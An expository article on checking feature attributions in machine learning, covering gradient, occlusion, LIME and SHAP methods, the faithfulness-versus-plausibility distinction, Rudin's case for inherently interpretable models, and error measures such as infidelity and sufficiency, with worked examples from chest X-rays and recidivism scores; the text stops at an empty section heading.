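# Verifiable feature attributions: checking explanations of black-box and interpretable models

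## What a feature attribution claims and what checking it would require

A feature attribution is an account of which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on for one prediction. It either gives each feature (a pixel, a word, a field in a loan application) a score or simply selects some of the features. Engineers and auditors use attributions because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow the computation even with access to all the parameters. A developer may use an attribution to find the cause of an error, and a doctor may use one to check whether a diagnosis is based on medical evidence. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed computing those reasons with an attribution method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria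 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this case at length. In all these uses, a wrong attribution is hard to detect because it looks much like a right one.

### The metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Because of this gap, ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, and 0.5 is guessing. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals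 but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% prevalence at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks were inferring the hospital from the image.

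A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. The study does not conclude that the pneumonia network also used the token. The heat maps came from the hospital-identifying network, and on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. A feature attribution should show whether the pneumonia network relied on the token for a given patient, but Zech and colleagues called the available methods inexact.

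DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied explanation methods to the diagnostic networks. They concluded that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors rather than on signs of disease, and the networks' failures at new hospitals support this conclusion. They also warn that good results on outside data do not rule out shortcuts. Detecting shortcuts therefore depends heavily on attributions.

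### Where the scores come from

Gradient methods compute the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. One backward pass through a network gives this number for every pixel. A saliency map is a picture of the sizes of these derivatives, and a common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, where the output may have levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the function $1-e^{-5x}$, which climbs from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at the end. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found similar behaviour in Inception, an image classifier, where the score for most images flattens out once the pixels reach about a fifth of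 their true intensity. Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by averaging the slope along a path from a reference input to the real one, but it requires choosing the reference.

Occlusion is cruder and easier to picture. A researcher covers a patch of the image with a filler value such as grey, runs the model again and records how far the output drops, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. For the X-ray, this would mean covering the token and measuring the change in the pneumonia probability. This is a removal test. LIME and SHAP also use removal tests, as do many of the procedures that researchers use to check them.

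LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes altered copies of an input by replacing many randomly chosen features at once. Each copy has a mask, a list with a 1 for every feature kept and a 0 for every feature replaced. LIME runs the model on all the copies and fits a linear equation, $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$, that predicts the model's output from the mask $z$. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. They describe a linear approximation of the model, which depends on how LIME makes and weights the copies.

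SHAP borrows a rule for dividing winnings that Lloyd Shapley devised for game theory in 1953. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and filler replaces the rest. Begin with nothing but filler, restore the features one at a time, credit each with the change its arrival makes, and average the credit over every possible order. For $d$ features, numbered 1 to $d$ and together forming the set $N$, feature $i$ gets

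$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on pure filler. Calculating them exactly takes $2^d$ values of $v$, which is infeasible for an image. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, therefore estimate them from a sample of masks, using a regression like LIME's with a special weighting.

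All of these are post hoc explanations, which means they are computed after training, by a method that played no part in it. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. For instance, a linear model adds up weighted feature values, and those weighted values are the attribution. In *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) describe the usual trade-off, in which such models give explanations people can check but often predict less well.

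### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. A system explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People will trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

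Neither a user's success with an explanation nor their approval of it measures its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since a person who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with human annotations, because an explanation must accurately describe the model's reasoning even when the model is wrong.

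In the X-ray example, a radiologist hopes to see a heat map over an inflamed patch of lung. If the network reads the token in the corner of the frame, that map is wrong even though it is plausible, and the correct map would highlight the corner and look broken. The radiologist's approval reflects prior knowledge of what pneumonia looks like. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning.

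Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. The maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method with an altered backward pass, hardly changed, so their persuasiveness came mostly from something other than what the network had learned. Newer evidence comes from explanation-guided learning, where developers train a model under constraints on its explanations. In experiments with controlled shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, and that better-behaved models did not necessarily have more plausible explanations.

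Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer assessing how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs to collecting counterexamples.

### Two marks and a maximum

Suppose a network recognises a hospital's X-rays by either of two marks. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 when its mark is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the output be $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. An X-ray with both marks has input (1, 1) and output 1.

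With 0 as the filler, the model's four possible outputs are $f(1,1)=f(1,0)=f(0,1)=1$ and $f(0,0)=0$. Occlusion removes one mark at a time, and since the other mark keeps the output at 1, both score 0. Shapley values average each mark's contribution over the two orders in which the marks can be added. In either order, the first mark added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each mark scores 1/2. Another approach is to find the smallest set of features that keeps the output at 1. Either mark alone is enough and the empty set is not, so there are two equally good answers.

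LIME gives attributions between those of occlusion and Shapley. Its coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2 when the four masks have equal weight, and both shrink towards zero as the weight on the copy with both marks missing shrinks towards zero. The gradient does not exist at this input because the two values tie. Raising $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount, but lowering it leaves the output unchanged.

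If the filler is 1 instead, replacing a mark doesn't change its value, so the output stays the same and every score is 0.

| | Filler 0 | Filler 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| Smallest selection that keeps the output | either mark alone | nothing |

The model is one line long and fully understood, but the attributions differ because each method measures something different. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one mark while the other stays. Shapley values divide up the difference in output between this image and one with neither mark. The smallest selection shows which marks are enough to produce the output. A reader told only that the first mark "scored 0" may well conclude that the network ignores it, which is false, since that mark decides the output on an image with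 no other mark.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network similar to the example, whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. The paper treats this as an underestimate of the inputs' importance. That is fair if the aim is to divide credit between the inputs, but zero is the right answer if the aim is to know what would happen with one input missing.

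The filler, meaning the value that replaces a removed feature, matters as much as the question, and no filler is neutral. If occlusion fills regions of an X-ray with black, any region that is already black scores 0, however the network uses it. This matters for chest X-rays, where healthy lung looks dark because it is full of air. Sarpong and Commey give another example, the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 when the reference is (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. An attribution is a claim about the model only when someone has fixed both the question and the removal rule.

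### What a check needs

Any check must therefore start with a precise claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that a bare attribution leaves open what it should be accurate about. A selection of pixels can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would suffice for it. In a four-feature model that they constructed, each of three attributions is best under a different published criterion of faithfulness. For the X-ray, "the network relied on the token" is too loose to check, but "replacing the token's pixels with the same corner of another radiograph lowers the pneumonia probability by at least 0.2 on average" could be shown to be false.

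A check also needs an observation that could refute the claim, here a drop smaller than 0.2. Some popular reassurances offer no such observation. Exact Shapley values add up to the difference in output for any model, so this sum is not evidence that they describe what the model relied on. An attribution could fail to match a radiologist's outline of the disease, but that comparison tests only plausibility.

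The hardest requirement is a test that does not itself cause the result. If a tester covers the token with a grey square, the network receives an image unlike any in its training data, an out-of-distribution input, for which its output may mean little. In an example from Bhalla and colleagues, painting the sky a uniform colour may drastically change the prediction of a classifier for cows and camels, even if the sky never mattered. The tester then cannot tell whether the attribution or the test is wrong. Pixels from another radiograph look more natural, but they may bring in another hospital's mark. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) guards against this problem by defining faithfulness as predicting the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, where the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

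Researchers have responded in four ways. Some replace black-box models with models whose own computation is the explanation. Others keep the black box, treat a post hoc attribution as an approximation, and judge it by how well it predicts the model's behaviour in tests chosen for that purpose. Bhalla and colleagues retrain the black-box model so that it handles the filler values that replace removed features, which makes removal tests fair. The most demanding response is to require a proof, for instance that the selected features determine the prediction whatever values the others take.

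## The case for models whose own computation is the explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for replacing black boxes with inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The paper concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her central argument is about what a post hoc explanation is, so a better explanation method would not be enough to answer it.

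### Why a separate explanation goes wrong somewhere

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simple model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, because people could get the same predictions from a model they can read. So if the black box does anything the simple model can't, the two must differ on some inputs. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a judge with one prisoner's file cannot know whether it is wrong for that prisoner. Rudin concludes that the judge can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

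The judge could, however, run both models on the file and see whether the predictions match. That would not show whether the models reached the same prediction for the same reason, and the argument is strongest on this point. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that never receives it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. If so, the explanation "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead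 of explanations.

The argument applies most directly to methods that fit a simpler model, as LIME does. It is weaker against a narrow statement about one input. For example, "Replacing the token's pixels lowers this patient's pneumonia probability by 0.3" can be exactly true of a network without being a substitute for it.

Rudin objects that narrow statements leave out too much. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the output is sensitive to, but not what the network does with them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare the map to an estate agent who says that the roof and backyard determined the price of a house, but not how. A more helpful agent would present comparable houses and show the calculation. They add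 that a developer with an interpretable model does not need LIME or SHAP, since the model already shows which variables it uses and how.

### Rules, trees and points

The simplest interpretable models are small enough to apply by hand. Rudin prints a complete one, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

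$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a further rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the attribution is the second rule. A defence lawyer can rerun the whole computation from the case file. Using fewer entries also reduces clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain an error. With three entries, the figure is about 3%.

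A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and its attribution is the list of results that led to the prediction. Those results are always enough to determine the prediction, but some may be superfluous. For example, the network from the previous section recognises a hospital by either of two marks. Written as a tree, it checks for the first mark and outputs 1 if that mark is present. Otherwise, it checks for the second. For an X-ray with only the second mark, the path is "first mark absent, second mark present", although the second mark alone guarantees an output of 1. *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining interpretable models, argues that explanations read off by inspection can be arbitrarily redundant in this way. It proposes computing non-redundant explanations instead, which can be done efficiently for trees and rule lists.

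A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, like the risk scores doctors add up at the bedside. Rudin gives one for arrest within three years of release, in which five items each add or subtract one point. Someone with no prior arrests scores −1 if released at 45 and 1 if released at 22, which a printed table converts to risks of 11.9% and 50.0%. The points for each item are the attribution, and each extra point multiplies anyone's odds of arrest by about 2.7.

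### Additive models and a check by arithmetic

A scoring system gives a feature the same weight everywhere, or cuts it into a few bands. A generalized additive model is more flexible. It gives each feature $x_i$ its own curve $f_i$, reads off the height of each curve at the person's value, and adds the heights to a constant called the intercept:

$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

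The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a total of 0 means an even chance.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model with three features to predict death from pneumonia. For one patient the intercept is −1.0, age contributes +1.2, temperature −0.5 and breathing rate +0.8. The total is 0.5, so the predicted probability of death is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62. Without the age contribution, the total is −0.7 and the probability is about 0.33. Anyone can check this with a calculator, without running the model on an altered patient record that might be out of distribution.

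Contributions add up in log-odds, so their effect on the probability depends on the rest of the sum. For a patient whose other terms total −4.0, the same +1.2 would raise the probability from 0.018 to only 0.057. The zero point is also a convention. A developer could lower the whole age curve by 0.3 and raise the intercept by 0.3 without changing any prediction, but the age contribution of +1.2 would become +0.9. Developers usually centre each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. The +1.2 is then the difference between the contribution of the patient's age and the average contribution of age across the training patients. An additive model therefore has a reference point, like the methods in the previous section, but the developer can state it once for the whole model.

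The explainable boosting machine, a version of the additive model from Microsoft Research, learns its curves from thousands of small decision trees. Training cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using only that feature, then adds a fraction of the tree to the model. Because each of these trees uses a single feature, the software can add together all the trees for age and plot the result as one curve, whereas an ensemble of thousands of trees would normally be a black box. The model can also include a limited number of feature pairs, such as age and temperature, each with a two-dimensional table of contributions. A pair's contribution belongs to both features jointly, so splitting it between them requires a further rule, such as Shapley's.

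In all these models, a reader can inspect every step from features to prediction. However, the curves do not show why the training data gave them their shapes, and a model with dozens of curves and pairs takes time to read.

### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives an example of what people can learn by reading a model's computation. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

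Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the prediction that they were at low risk would have sent them home without that care. The researchers decided against using the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other patterns like this it had learned.

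Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models with pairwise terms on pneumonia data, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. This time a doctor could see it in the printed model, and a developer could delete or redraw that term. A tester could have found the same effect in the neural network by switching asthma on and off in the patient records, but only after suspecting asthma. Doctors can review every term in an additive model, including the ones nobody had thought to question. They still need medical knowledge to recognize the problem, because the asthma term accurately described both the model and the data.

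The contrast is less sharp for X-ray images. Rudin cites the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, whose network picked up signs of the X-ray equipment, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. She thus concedes that a post hoc explanation can sometimes expose a shortcut too.

### Neural networks with readable parts

A curve for each pixel of an X-ray would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images and text, developers therefore keep a neural network and constrain part of it.

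Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Rudin is one of the paper's authors. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of at least 128 numbers at each. A prototype is another list of the same length, and each of the 200 species has ten of them. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance $d^2$ to every position in the grid, converts it to a similarity score

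$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

and keeps the highest score. Since $\epsilon$ is a small constant, a close match gives a large score and a poor match gives a score near zero. The last layer multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest grid entry from a training image of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph that a user can look at. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototypical head with a score of 6.499 and the wing matched a prototypical wing with 4.392. The model weights these scores and adds them to the sum that decides the species. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a heat map computed afterwards, which plays no part in the classification.

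A user can read the steps from the similarity scores to the prediction, but everything from the pixels to the grid is an ordinary deep network. The user can confirm that 6.499 went into the sum, but cannot tell why the network gives these two heads similar lists of numbers. The similarity could depend on colour, shape or something a person would never notice. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method to explain the prototypes after training. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) object in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the heat maps do not accurately show which pixels a match depends on. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that the prototypes tend to repeat one another.

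Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts where ProtoPNet uses picture parts. One network, $\phi$, converts the input into a score for each concept, and a second function, $\psi$, predicts the label from those scores alone. Developers train $\phi$ on examples that people have labelled for each concept. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "fluid around the lung" and "cloudy patch in the lower lobe". If $\psi$ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of concept scores, and a radiologist can check it as in the additive example. A radiologist who sees no fluid can also correct the fluid score and recompute the prediction. But the attribution only explains how the concept scores produce the label. Because $\phi$ is still a black box, the radiologist cannot tell from a high score for "cloudy patch" which pixels produced it, or whether the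 metal token was among them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper by the developer Guide Labs, applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of over 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible output token is exactly the sum of the concept contributions and a reported remainder that belongs to no concept. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters, and the concepts are computed from the output of a large transformer that people cannot read in the same way. The paper therefore limits its guarantee to specified attribution questions and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Interpreting the exact sum also depends on accurate labels, since a concept named "sports" may also carry information about gender.

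B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, return to attributions over pixels. They belong to a class that Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, call weight-input aligned models. An ordinary unit in a network computes the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. A B-cos unit keeps its weights at length 1 and shrinks the sum when the weights and the input point in different directions:

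$$\text{output}=(w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}.$$

With $B$ above 1, a unit gives a large output only when its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task. For any one input, the shrinking factors are constants, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, $W(x)\,x$. Each pixel's term in that sum is its attribution.

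The weights $W(x)$ change with the input, though, and a deep computation sets them. A B-cos attribution is therefore an exact breakdown of one output, but it does not predict what will happen when a feature is removed. This is true even for a single unit. Let $B=2$, $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(3,\,4)$. The weights and the input are perfectly aligned, so the output is 5, and the two features contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the first feature to 0 leaves a weighted sum of 3.2, but the cosine also falls to 0.8, which reduces the output to 2.56. The output has dropped by 2.44, although the first feature's attribution was 1.8. In an additive model, deleting a term changes the log-odds by exactly that term.

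### What the position does not claim

Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones, and they often prefer the former. By that standard, a short rule list is much more interpretable than a prototype network, though both count as inherently interpretable. Their survey defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, but the constraints differ from field to field. It also exempts much of machine learning. Interpretable models probably aren't needed for advertising, or for software that outlines the chambers of the heart for a doctor who can correct the result.

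Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may well decide that it does not deserve trust. Such a model also does not reveal causes. A recidivism model that relies on age does not show that age causes crime, and a different model with the same accuracy might rely on other variables.

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate than black boxes. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but allows that such problems may exist. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform. How often interpretable models perform equally well is disputed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods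 by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model.

More recent work from Rudin's group also separates interpretability from openness. Companies may avoid interpretable models because every honest explanation helps a competitor copy the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes explanations that reveal as little as possible. Its models are sets of rules, any one of which is enough to reject a loan application. An explanation counts as faithful if it includes all the conditions of a rule that rejects the applicant, and the lender may add other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may tell a 19-year-old that the reason was "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The added age condition conceals that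 the model rejects everyone with an income that low.

Zhong and colleagues defend the practice by pointing out that the lender could split the rule into one for younger applicants and one for older ones without changing any decision. The stated conditions do guarantee the rejection. But the applicant will probably conclude that age counted against them, when it made no difference in this model, and they can't find that out from the explanation alone.

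## The case for testing post hoc attributions as approximations

Rudin's remedy requires replacing the model. A hospital that has already bought a pneumonia network, or an auditor examining one, may be unable to do that. A post hoc method explains the existing network without changing its predictions. Defenders of these methods can accept Rudin's premise that an explanation will differ from the model somewhere and still hold that it can be useful. On their view, an approximation is good enough for a purpose if its measured error is small enough. Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to set this kind of standard by defining when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

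### The defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these explanations against critics who hold that they cannot improve a doctor's understanding because they only approximate the black box's reasoning. One group of critics called them "fool's gold". The three philosophers reply that human experts have the same defect, since a doctor's stated reasons often don't match the process that produced the judgement, and colleagues rely on them anyway. They also cite the philosopher Andrés Páez's point that scientists gain understanding from idealisations and simulations that are literally false.

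Hatherley and colleagues' main empirical evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used a black box to help them look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had saliency masks than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the black box when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But in some other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite, explanations made people defer to the machine more, or made the person and machine together perform worse than they did without explanations. Hatherley and colleagues think safeguards can reduce these risks, such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

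The radiologists' gain shows that the masks were useful, but not that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights sensible words only when its answer is right, would produce the same kind of gain. A study by Wang and Yin (2021) is better evidence for the defence because it found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. If an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour correctly, it has captured something about the model, and a tester can measure how much without asking anyone's opinion.

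But a single explanation does not support such predictions by itself. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that for a complex model, an explanation of one prediction gives no tangible information about the decision function unless someone adds an assumption. For example, the developer might assert that the function is simple, or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. If the slope is 0.034 at one point, the function could still do almost anything a short distance away. So the defence also needs to specify the region over which the approximation is supposed to hold and its error there.

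### A simple model fitted to a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave this idea a general form, which they call local function approximation. Let $f$ be the black box, $x_0$ the input, and $G$ a class of simple models, here linear ones. A random perturbation $\xi$, drawn from a distribution $Z$, produces altered copies of $x_0$. The copies make up the neighbourhood. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss over them:

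$$g^*=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how much the two models differ on one altered copy. Its average can be zero only if the models agree on every copy or, when the loss compares slopes, differ only by a constant.

Han and colleagues prove that eight well-known methods are fits of this kind, and six of those methods appear below. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP uses regression to estimate SHAP's scores.

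| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise of a fixed size | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | masks features one at a time | outputs |
| LIME | masks random sets, with more weight near the original | outputs |
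| KernelSHAP | masks random sets, with Shapley's weights | outputs |

Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, do not fit the scheme.

The framework helps to explain why methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of that disagreement may come from fitting different neighbourhoods. For the function $1-e^{-5x}$ used earlier, at $x=1$, the gradient is 0.034 and Integrated Gradients, starting from 0, gives 0.993. Each number is a good approximation only over its own neighbourhood. If $x$ falls to 0.9, the output drops by 0.004. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.003, while a slope of 0.993 predicts 0.099. If $x$ falls to 0, the output drops by 0.993, as Integrated Gradients predicts, while the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.034.

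Han and colleagues generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem. If $d$ is the smallest worst-case loss that any model in $G$ can achieve over all possible inputs, then however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. For the curve above, $d$ is about 0.24. Any straight line a method returns misses the curve by at least that much somewhere between 0 and 1, so its worst loss is at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that contains that point.

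The proof is short because the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It places no limit on how good an explanation can be in the neighbourhood somebody cares about, and the neighbourhood where the explanation does badly may be far from any real patient. Other researchers have proved impossibility theorems that constrain some of these methods more tightly. If the black box is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem places no constraint on the explanation. In effect, the theorem restates Rudin's point that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, with the useful addition that a developer can choose where it should be right. Han and colleagues conclude that searching for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

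They also propose that when the black box belongs to the class $G$, a method should at minimum be able to recover it exactly for some choice of noise distribution. A developer can test this on a linear model, where the right answer is known.

Specifying the neighbourhood determines the best linear fit, but that fit may still be poor. In the earlier example of a network that recognises a hospital by either of two marks, LIME with equal weights fits $0.25+0.5z_1+0.5z_2$, giving each mark a score of 1/2. This equation predicts 1.25 when both marks are present, 0.75 when one is, and 0.25 when neither is, while the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The best linear approximation is therefore wrong by 0.25 on every mask, and a developer who publishes the two scores should also publish that error. The error must be measured on fresh samples, because the linear model may overfit the few altered copies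 it was fitted to. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that sets aside some of these copies for testing.

### Three measures of error

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the same idea to any list of scores, whatever method produced it. Let $\phi$ be the scores and let $I$ be a perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input $x$. The scores predict that the output will fall by $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

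$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020 for explanations that select features instead of scoring them. Let $R$ be the selection, $x^{R}$ the input with only the selected features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the selected features removed. With $f$ as the probability of the predicted class,

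$$\text{SUFF}(R)=f(x)-f(x^{R}),\qquad \text{COMP}(R)=f(x)-f(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The first measure is the sufficiency gap, the drop in predicted probability when the model sees only the selected features. Lower is better. The second is comprehensiveness, the drop when those features are removed, and higher is better.

It would be convenient if a good explanation did well on all three. To see why it may not, add a shadow on the lung, $x_3$, to the network that reads two hospital marks, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

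$$f=0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3.$$

All three features are present, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. The filler is 0. If an explanation selects the first mark, keeping only that mark gives an output of 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. Removing it changes nothing because the second mark substitutes for it, so comprehensiveness is 0. If another explanation selects the shadow, keeping only the shadow gives 0.4 and removing it gives 0.6, so the gap is 0.6 and comprehensiveness is 0.4.

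| Selection | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first mark scores higher than the shadow on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness. The best pair of features also differs between the two measures. One mark plus the shadow reproduces the output perfectly, but removing both marks changes the output more. Because the marks are redundant, keeping one is enough to preserve their effect, but eliminating it requires removing both. Only the selection of all three features is best on both measures, and that selection is uninformative.

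Infidelity can rank the same two attributions of the same model differently, depending on which removals the tester uses. Occlusion gives the three features scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, while their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the tester removes one feature at a time, with equal probability, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. If the tester draws equally from all seven ways of removing one or more features, occlusion has 0.10 and the Shapley values have 0.05.

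Every number here is exact, so none of this comes from noise or a shortage of data. Separately, a filler value that skews the model's output can distort all three measures at once.

### Choosing a measure

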